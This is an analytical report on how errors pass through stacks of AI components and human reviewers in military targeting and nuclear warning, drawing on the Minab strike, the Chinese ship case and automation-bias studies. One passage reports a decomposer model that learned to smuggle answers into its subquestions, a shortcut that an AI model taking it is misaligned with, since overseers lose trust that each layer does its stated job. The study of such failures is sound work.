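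Wu and colleagues experimented on part of a driving system. One model compares the pictures from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between them. Distance is a constant divided by disparity. A simple program converts the disparities into a three-dimensional map, which separate detectors search for cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained one version of the disparity model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. Replacing the first with the second reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two types of detector on the new output and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms.

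| Detector | Old disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four detectors got worse, and the fourth lost about two points on a second measure, which scores positions as seen from above.

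Wu and colleagues attribute the result for cars to the upstream error. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond, and most cars are far away, where small disparity errors matter most. If the distance in metres is 400 divided by the disparity in pixels, a disparity of 40 pixels means 10 metres and a disparity of 8 pixels means 50 metres. An estimate one pixel too low puts the near object 0.3 metres too far away and the distant one 7 metres too far. The car result therefore partly reflects a badly chosen test, since developers who had judged the new model by its errors in distance might never have called it an improvement.

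The pedestrian result is harder to dismiss, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new model beat the old one with both detectors. Point-RCNN still reached only 34.2, about what the original system had achieved with all the data.

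The drops for cars are small, and the scores come without margins of error. A large enough improvement does help, since true disparities raised every score by 19 points or more (last column). The experiment shows that a modest gain on a component's own test does not guarantee a gain for the system.

### Changing anything changes everything

A system that combines the outputs of several models can also get worse when one of them improves. Suppose one detector misses 3% of vehicles and another misses a different 2%. A system that reports a vehicle whenever either detector does so misses none. Replacing the first detector with a copy of the second lowers its miss rate from 3% to 2% but raises the system's from zero to 2%. Wu and colleagues call this an increase in upstream compatibility error, because the best version of one model depends on the other. Retraining the later layer cannot restore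 the information that the first detector used to supply.

Engineers at Google had described the general problem years earlier when writing about technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in building software create later. They summed it up as "changing anything changes everything" and called the cause entanglement. Because a learned component has no complete specification, later components come to depend on whatever it does, including its mistakes.

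An update can improve a classifier's average score and still introduce new errors. Suppose it raises accuracy from 90% to 93% on 1,000 objects by correcting 70 errors and making 40 new ones. The classifier makes 30 fewer errors overall, but a later layer now receives wrong labels for 40 objects that the classifier used to label correctly. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises judging updates by overall performance alone for this reason. Developers therefore need to retest later layers after an update.

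Updates to language models can change behaviour even more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on an earlier set of AA-Omniscience questions fell from 92% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. That is a clear improvement for most users, but a program that had always received an answer from the old model would now get many refusals. If it recorded "no answer" as "no threat found", it would miss more threats after the update.

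Models can become entangled even when none has trained on another's output. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a chain of language models that designs optical chips. When the researchers used the most accurate model for each step, only one step improved, and the success rate of the whole chain did not. The step that selects components did worse than in any chain built on a single model. In several trials, the model at that step failed to fit the previous model's output into the required template.

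Training all the layers together would let them adapt to one another, but it can also change what each layer does. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao and Srinivasan (2026) trained a system in which one language model splits a question into smaller ones and a second model solves them. Accuracy rose, largely because the first model learned to put the answer into the smaller questions. When the researchers restricted it to splitting questions, 86% of the gain disappeared. In a military stack, a similar shortcut could let the detector influence the recommendation directly, while the layers between them appeared to confirm it.

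### Mistakes the next layer has never met

In a stack of learned components, distribution shift can come from the previous component as well as from changes in the environment, such as the weather. Some of the boxes that the drone's detector draws in use contain pipes, shadows or halves of two trucks, and the classifier's calibration does not apply to those boxes.

Suppose the classifier reports 95% confidence on every box and is right on 95% of the boxes that contain a vehicle. In use, 100 of every 1,000 boxes contain no vehicle, and the classifier gets all of these wrong because it has no label for them. It is then right on 855 of the 1,000 boxes, or 85.5%, but still reports 95% confidence. The classifier was well calibrated and is now overconfident, although nobody has changed it.

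Burton expresses the safety requirement for a learned component as a contract that should hold for every input i:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

A component's contract requires its output to satisfy certain guarantees only if its input meets certain assumptions. The classifier's contract might assume that every box it receives contains exactly one vehicle. If a box contains drainage pipes instead, the contract requires nothing of the output, so the classifier can label the pipes a rocket launcher without violating the contract. Burton notes that developers need a separate argument that the assumptions hold in operation. In a stack, part of that argument must address errors made by the previous layer.

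Standard remedies for distribution shift don't always work between layers. One remedy gives extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Wu and colleagues point out that it can't be applied directly after an update unless the old and new inputs have the same form. It also can't help if no training example resembles the new inputs.

Drift also affects checks at the end of a chain. Mezzi and colleagues assumed that the last classifier in their pipeline is as accurate on code altered by the repair tool as on ordinary code. But a failed repair might remove the pattern that the classifier relies on and leave the vulnerability in place. In the AIBugHunter example, 423 of the flagged samples remain vulnerable after the repair step. A final check would miss about 59 of them at the published recall of 0.86, and about 212 if its recall on altered code were only 0.5.

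## Do the people in a command chain catch the errors?

A commander at the top of the drone's stack reads a list of options. Other people may work lower down, such as an analyst who asks a language model a question and forwards the answer. Each person acts as a layer with the two rates used earlier: p, the chance of turning a right input into a wrong output, and c, the correction rate.

A person's correction rate is itself a product. To stop a strike on the drainage pipes, the commander has to look at something besides the recommendation, notice a conflict and act on it in time:

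c = P(look) × P(notice | look) × P(act in time | notice).

Suppose the commander opens the drone's images for one recommendation in ten, spots the problem in 80% of the wrong recommendations checked this way, and stops 90% of the ones spotted. The commander then corrects 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2% of all wrong recommendations. Training the commander to read images perfectly would raise this only to 9%, but opening the images for half of the recommendations would raise it to 36%.

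Review can also introduce errors. If the commander wrongly rejects 1% of sound recommendations, a correction rate of 7.2% reduces the total number of errors only when more than 12% of the recommendations are wrong. With a correction rate of 36%, that threshold falls to 2.7%. But this calculation counts every error equally, and a commander who considers a mistaken strike far worse than a needless delay may want the review even below the threshold.

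### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The planned interception of a Chinese ship, mentioned at the start of this report, took place during that war. All public information about it comes from one CNN story by Lillis and Cohen, who relied on four unnamed people.

The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which made the claim look like the product of ordinary intelligence work. The report circulated within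 the military.

Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. Then officials examined the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

Some retellings credit the wrong person with catching the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In Schuler's account, that analyst had used the chatbot and passed the error on, despite having the source material from the start. Officials further along the chain found the error later by going back to that material.

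CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's story also leaves open how the error was discovered. A rule may have required the check, in which case similar errors would probably get the same check. But if one official acted on a hunch, the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty.

We can't infer from this case how often people catch such errors, because a plan to board a Chinese ship draws more scrutiny than a routine database entry, and news stories about close calls cover only the false reports that someone caught. CNN also reported that US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

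### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and most of the dead were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts range from about 150 to 175.

The evidence for US responsibility is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported that an internal military investigation had found the US responsible, and that satellite images and verified videos supported this finding. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

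News organisations also agree that the building had once been part of an Iranian military site and that the basic error was US target data still listing it as one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

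The record was right when someone made it and became wrong when the building changed use. Every later step that relied on it, whether a person or a program carried it out, started from a false input, so this could happen without any learned component failing.

Evidence against the record was not hard to find. Public information showed a school at the site, and newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. But according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. Repeated reviews of the same outdated material can all miss the same error.

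In the Los Angeles Times account, the warning never reached the people choosing targets. In July, a HuffPost Greece article (Σγούρδου, 2026) relayed a CNN report that US personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the database. Both accounts may be true, since they may concern different warnings. Linking the databases would fix the problem of warnings not reaching people, but would do little about people ignoring the warnings they receive.

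US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

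### What part Maven played

Accounts of Maven's role conflict. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises another Bloomberg report, in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. That is a weaker claim than the headline makes. In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

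Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and Semafor's sources also blamed humans. These statements fit Bloomberg's reporting better than the headlines suggest. Software can recommend striking a building because a database lists it as military, and an officer can approve the strike because of both the recommendation and the database listing. If the listing is wrong, the officer would see two apparent confirmations that both come from the same error.

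The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but they were still unpublished in late October. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the investigation was nearly finished and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted the findings withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

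Many critics blame the speed of the campaign, but planners can check targets well before a strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. If checking one target against recent images took half an hour, checking 13,000 would take 6,500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for forty analysts. An armed force of that size could afford them, but trained analysts may be harder to find, since Shanahan said that as early as 2017 there were barely any people to fill targeting jobs.

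### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Targeting staff use more public information, and commanders have tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

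In the formula, a flag raises the chance that someone looks. Its value depends on what the program behind it compares. A program that rereads the same database would find no conflict in the Minab entry, but one that compares the entry with a current public map could find the school. The added public sources therefore probably matter more than the extra round of analysis. Checking the age of the data might also have been enough. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms of this kind can already flag old data and prompt further verification, which would make this a preventable configuration error.

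The upgraded Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an analyst rejects a target because of a flag and nobody changes the database entry, the same building can appear on the next list again. No public figures show how many wrong targets the new checks catch, or how often they flag correct ones.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Military crews had trouble with automated advice long before it came from trained models. The Patriot is a US air defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and can recommend firing at them or fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software followed programmed rules, so these cases are evidence about people working with automation, not about learned components.

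On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to a board of inquiry, whose findings the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. To the battery's crew, the aircraft appeared to be a missile heading for them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they could not easily consult units with a wider view of the airspace.

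The crew had the authority to stop the engagement but almost nothing to base a refusal on. The board also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms.

On 2 April a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby, which meant the software could not fire until a person readied them. Patriot radars then showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer sensibly ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them and not realising that this would lead to a launch. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

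In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the performance of the Army's Patriot air defence system. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, contrast this with the Navy's Aegis system, where training and doctrine leave more of the judgement to the crew.

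More human judgement has not prevented similar accidents at sea. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had taken for an enemy missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the officer directing the group's response did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

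### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can measure how often people correct a machine's errors, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. Accidents can't provide this rate, since nobody records how many times people overruled a machine without incident. Researchers distinguish two forms of automation bias in these experiments. A person may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it.

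Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured how often people catch an automated aid's errors. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with help from an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed 41% of these events, while those without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were fully reliable.

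Professionals also miss errors. In an experiment with airline pilots that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Every pilot who received the warning shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Afterwards, about two thirds of them remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there, so people's own reports are a poor way to find out whether they checked a warning.

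Experience helps people catch errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast scans looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, and some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
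| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The right-hand column is a direct estimate of c. The most experienced group corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but still accepted or worsened over half of the wrong suggestions it received. The three groups are almost equal in the middle column, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have shown the difference between them. All three groups could see the scan itself, an advantage that a commander reading a briefing lacks.

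Advice from language models has similar effects. In a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed patients from written cases and could see a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Since only half of their cases came with faulty recommendations, the drop on those cases was probably about 24 percentage points. The trial was small, but the participants already had the training that organisations often propose as a remedy.

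### Experiments on military decisions

The largest study in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). Horowitz and Kahn showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers.

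Participants were more willing to switch when the task was hard or when the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more likely to over-rely on AI than no course would. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show how a course would change any one of them.

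Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their initial choices to about 50% on their final ones.

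The participants in these two studies were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their decisions. Trained officers who must answer for a strike may behave differently. In later work, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They also found that pairs of people monitoring an automated aid made about as many errors as individuals, so a second signature on a strike order may add less protection than it appears to.

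People can still be useful reviewers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. In the two-rate model, this is probably because people who know less than the machine reject too much of its good advice and accept too much of its bad advice. An armed force should expect people to contribute less as models improve, unless they have information that the models lack.

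### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As a machine improves, its reviewer gets less practice at finding its errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) measured the effect of rarity on people looking for tools among other objects, a task that resembles screening luggage. They changed how often the tools appeared but kept them equally hard to see.

| Share of images containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
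|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People searching for a tool gave up sooner when it was rare, and they needed stronger evidence before they reported one. This makes some sense because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, but it is dangerous when the rare case is the one that matters.

Suppose these miss rates applied to a commander reviewing assessments. If 10% of the assessments are wrong, the commander misses 16% of the errors, so 1.6% of all assessments are errors that get through. If a better model cuts the share of wrong assessments to 1%, the commander misses 30% of the errors, so 0.3% of all assessments are errors that get through. The better model makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get through falls only to about a fifth. The chain is still safer overall, but its designers would be wrong to assume that the commander still catches the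 same share of errors.

People also become less alert when a system performs steadily. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people supervise an automated system while they did two other tasks. They detected about 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. The other tasks matter because people with nothing else to do have less reason to leave the machine unwatched, and a watch officer in a command post usually has other work.

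### A reader who sees only the summary

All of these participants could see some evidence of their own, but many people in a command chain can't. Say 1,000 written assessments reach an officer, and 50 are false. If the false ones read as convincingly as the true ones, the officer can only guess which to reject. Rejecting 100 would remove about 5 false assessments and 95 true ones. About 45 of the remaining 900 would be false, which is still 5%.

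An officer's general knowledge helps identify false assessments better than guessing does, but it is most useful for deciding which assessments to check against their sources. Suppose 50 of 1,000 assessments are false, and something strikes the officer as odd in 30% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Rejecting all the odd ones removes 15 false assessments and 95 true ones, and lowers the false share from 5% to 3.9%. If the officer instead compares those 110 assessments with their sources and detects 80% of the false ones, the false share falls to 3.8% and no true assessment is lost.

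Fluent text weakens even that signal. The chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship reached its readers in the usual format of an intelligence report, which removed one possible reason for doubt. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the data's origin. Language models that review text without its sources, as GPT-4o did in the chain of financial agents, cannot check that origin either.

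### Is a human decision-maker the essential safeguard?

Armed forces usually answer worries about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) wants armed forces to go further by requiring human verification of lethal actions and independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI.

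The case for this position rests partly on the limits of data and training. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) argues that some uncertainty about an enemy's next move will remain however much data a system has, so commanders must still exercise judgement. A model may also meet conditions that its training did not cover, and a person may notice this even when the model gives no sign of it. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's report of American missiles. People can also weigh consequences that no layer of a stack was built to consider. For example, the officials who stopped the boarding may have looked harder because the ship was Chinese.

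Keating takes the opposite view, that a human in the loop does not remove the risks of AI in war. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza, even though it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made a similar argument to the US Congress in September. If everything a person sees has passed through models, their approval adds no new evidence.

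Keating also calls the ship case a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who apparently trusted the chatbot's answer enough to report it, although nothing public shows what the analyst checked first. It fits the officials less well, because they had the same report and still went back to the intelligence behind it. The case supports both defenders and critics of human oversight. People stopped the operation, and no machine is known to have flagged the error, but the analyst and everyone who helped launch the aircraft had already missed it.

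Separating "human oversight" into looking, noticing and acting resolves much of the disagreement. The experiments give good reason to distrust a person who is asked only to approve or reject. They give less reason to distrust someone who has independent evidence, enough time and some cause for suspicion, because few experiments tested people under those conditions. No armed force has published the share of wrong recommendations that its officers reject in actual operations, which is the figure that would help most.

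The officials in the ship case could also compare the chatbot's account of the manifest with the intelligence itself, which existed separately. This kind of check may become harder. In the drone's stack, the classifier has already written its label into the track database, so a suspicious commander who looks there also finds a rocket launcher, and can see the pipes only in the original image.

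## Why is nuclear warning the hardest case?

The drone's commander could hold the convoy for an hour while someone looked at the original image, but a president who hears that missiles are approaching may have only minutes to decide what to do. Nearly all such alarms are also false.

### From the satellite to the president

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a leader learns of an attack and sends orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of these systems also serve conventional forces.

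The warning side of NC3 is a decision stack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within seconds of launch, and radars track the missile independently once it rises above the horizon. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes the next steps. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, assesses the satellite and radar data against current intelligence and passes its judgement up the chain. If confidence in the warning is medium or high, the president and advisers hold an emergency conference, hear the options and decide whether to launch.

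| Layer | What it does | Possible uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detect a launch by its heat, then track the missile by radar | Removing false tracks, telling warheads from decoys |
| Warning centres | Combine the sensor data and issue an alert | Merging satellite and radar data, spotting faulty sensors |
| Assessment | Compares the alert with intelligence about the adversary | Finding connections in large amounts of intelligence |
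| Leader's conference | Presents the threat and the options | Simulating outcomes, suggesting courses of action |
| Orders | Carry the decision to submarines, bombers and missile silos | Routing messages through damaged networks |

Much of the system is secret, so Saltini and colleagues inferred many of these uses from public statements and official documents.

A missile takes between 8 and 35 minutes to arrive, depending on its trajectory. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) traces the American timetable to 1979, when the United States adopted a policy of being able to launch its Minuteman missiles within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, the call to the president and the decision. If the sequence takes as long when the missile's flight is eight minutes,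 at most three minutes remain for those steps.

This deadline is partly a policy choice. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike, so the United States could still retaliate after waiting. They propose that a president should be able to order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. They concede that an adversary might fake a convincing attack on several systems at once, then cut communications so the cancellation never arrives.

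### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the warning system decides once every ten minutes, a period called an alert window, whether an attack is under way, and that there is one real attack per million windows. Suppose also that a channel (a sensor and the software that interprets its data) detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one out of every thousand harmless windows. These rates are invented because the real ones are not public.

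Over a million windows, the channel raises about 1,000 false alarms and will almost certainly detect the one real attack. So only about one alarm in a thousand, or 0.1%, is real. In general,

P(attack | alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate (how often attacks occur), d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Raising d from 99% to 100% would change almost nothing, because the false alarms would still outnumber the attack by a thousand to one. Overall accuracy is no help either. A program that always reported "no attack" would be right in 999,999 windows out of a million.

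A second channel helps a great deal if its false alarms are independent of the first channel's. Both then raise a false alarm in the same window only once in a million windows, as often as a real attack occurs. If the channels share some false alarms, the common-cause formula used earlier for two detectors gives the joint rate.

| What raises the alarm | False alarms per million windows | Chance that the alarm is real |
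|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two channels, independent false alarms | 1 | 50% |
| Two channels, a tenth of false alarms shared | 101 | 1% |
| Two channels, all false alarms shared | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Requiring both channels to agree has a price, since the system now misses about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

Even these figures are probably too high. One attack per million ten-minute windows is about one every 19 years, yet no missile warning system has ever had a real nuclear attack to report. If attacks were ten times rarer than assumed, only 9% of the alarms on which two independent channels agreed would be real.

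The calculation explains why the United States requires at least two different and independent sensor systems to detect a potential threat before it triggers an alert, a rule that Saltini and colleagues describe. Engineers call this dual phenomenology, because the sensors respond to different physical effects. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket engine to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. Space debris may look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning engine for the satellite to detect.

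A single learned model could undo this protection if it received both the satellite and radar data and reported whether an attack was under way. The two sensors would still be physically different, but the warning centre would receive the model's mistake as a finding supported by both. In the worst case, both sensors would appear to support every false alarm, and the chance that an alarm is real would fall from 50% back to 0.1%.

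Separate models for each sensor could also make the same mistakes. Real launches are rare, so Falcone and colleagues expect developers to train warning models on simulations, which depend on intelligence about the adversary's missiles. If that intelligence is wrong, the satellite and radar models can both be wrong. A model trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might also misclassify a new North Korean one.

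Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines information from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources and finds connections that analysts might miss. With such a model, the two-sensor rule still works if each sensor's own software has to raise an alarm before the data reaches the model, but not if the model's output is what counts as confirmation.

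All these figures treat errors as accidents, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. Someone who feeds false data into the warning system would try to fool both channels, and we can't tell from independence measured in peacetime how likely that is to succeed. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous kind of cyberattack for nuclear escalation. The evidence is indirect, though, and the studies of past cyber operations and war games that the article reviews found little sign that such operations make crises more violent.

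### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, data from a test scenario entered NORAD's live warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. The sensors had worked properly, but the error arose in the computers that processed their data. Staff resolved it by checking the radars, which showed no missiles. NORAD later tightened its rules on evidence.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of a missile attack. A caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that 220 missiles were on their way, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to inform the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Again the fault occurred downstream of the sensors, which had detected nothing.

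In September 1983, the sensor layer itself failed when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles and reported them with the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before any other sensor could confirm or rule out an attack. Sankaran quotes his explanation that when people start a war, "they don't start it with only five missiles." Soviet ground radars later detected no missiles.

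Petrov's reasoning counts as evidence in the base-rate calculation. Suppose one real first strike in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50. Petrov drew on knowledge of how states plan nuclear wars, which the satellite software could not use.

The two American alarms also show that the two-sensor rule protects against errors in a sensor, but not against errors that enter after the data from both sensors are combined. People caught the 1979 and 1980 errors by going back to the sensors. A learned model that merges satellite and radar data would work at the same stage where those errors arose. Falcone and colleagues open their article with a fictional sergeant in 2028 who receives a missile warning and wants to check the raw data, as in the past, but finds that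 the new machine-learning tools no longer give access to them. Designers of real systems have to decide whether operators keep that access.

### Errors from outside the nuclear system

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, argues that the debate has neglected the danger of AI in the intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems around the nuclear ones. It has concentrated instead on the danger of a machine that launches weapons by itself, which he considers well understood and relatively easy to prohibit.

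The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more networks, sensors and platforms feed into them or could. An error by an image-recognition model in Maven, or by a language model used to summarise reports, could pass through several of these systems and end up in an assessment that a president reads. Leaders might not know that AI was involved. Shanahan adds that automation bias would make them less likely to question the result in a crisis.

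The base-rate formula shows one way this could happen without any fault in the warning sensors. NORAD assesses an alarm in light of current intelligence, which in effect supplies the base rate, b. If a false report convinced the staff that an attack was a hundred times as likely as it really is, they would judge the same alarms much more likely to be real.

| Alarm | True chance of an attack | Chance the misled staff would infer |
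|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two channels, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1% | 49% |
| Two channels, independent false alarms | 50% | 99% |

No staff calculates like this under pressure, and a false report would do this kind of harm only if a false alarm came while people still believed the report. That combination is unlikely at any given moment. But some nuclear decisions do not begin with an alarm. As Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios, and they then rely more on intelligence assessments. More time also gives people a better chance of finding an error, as they did with the Chinese ship.

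That case is the closest public example of what Shanahan describes, although it did not involve a nuclear decision. No public case shows an AI error reaching a decision about nuclear weapons, and one would be hard to find because, as Shanahan argues, the error might go unnoticed.

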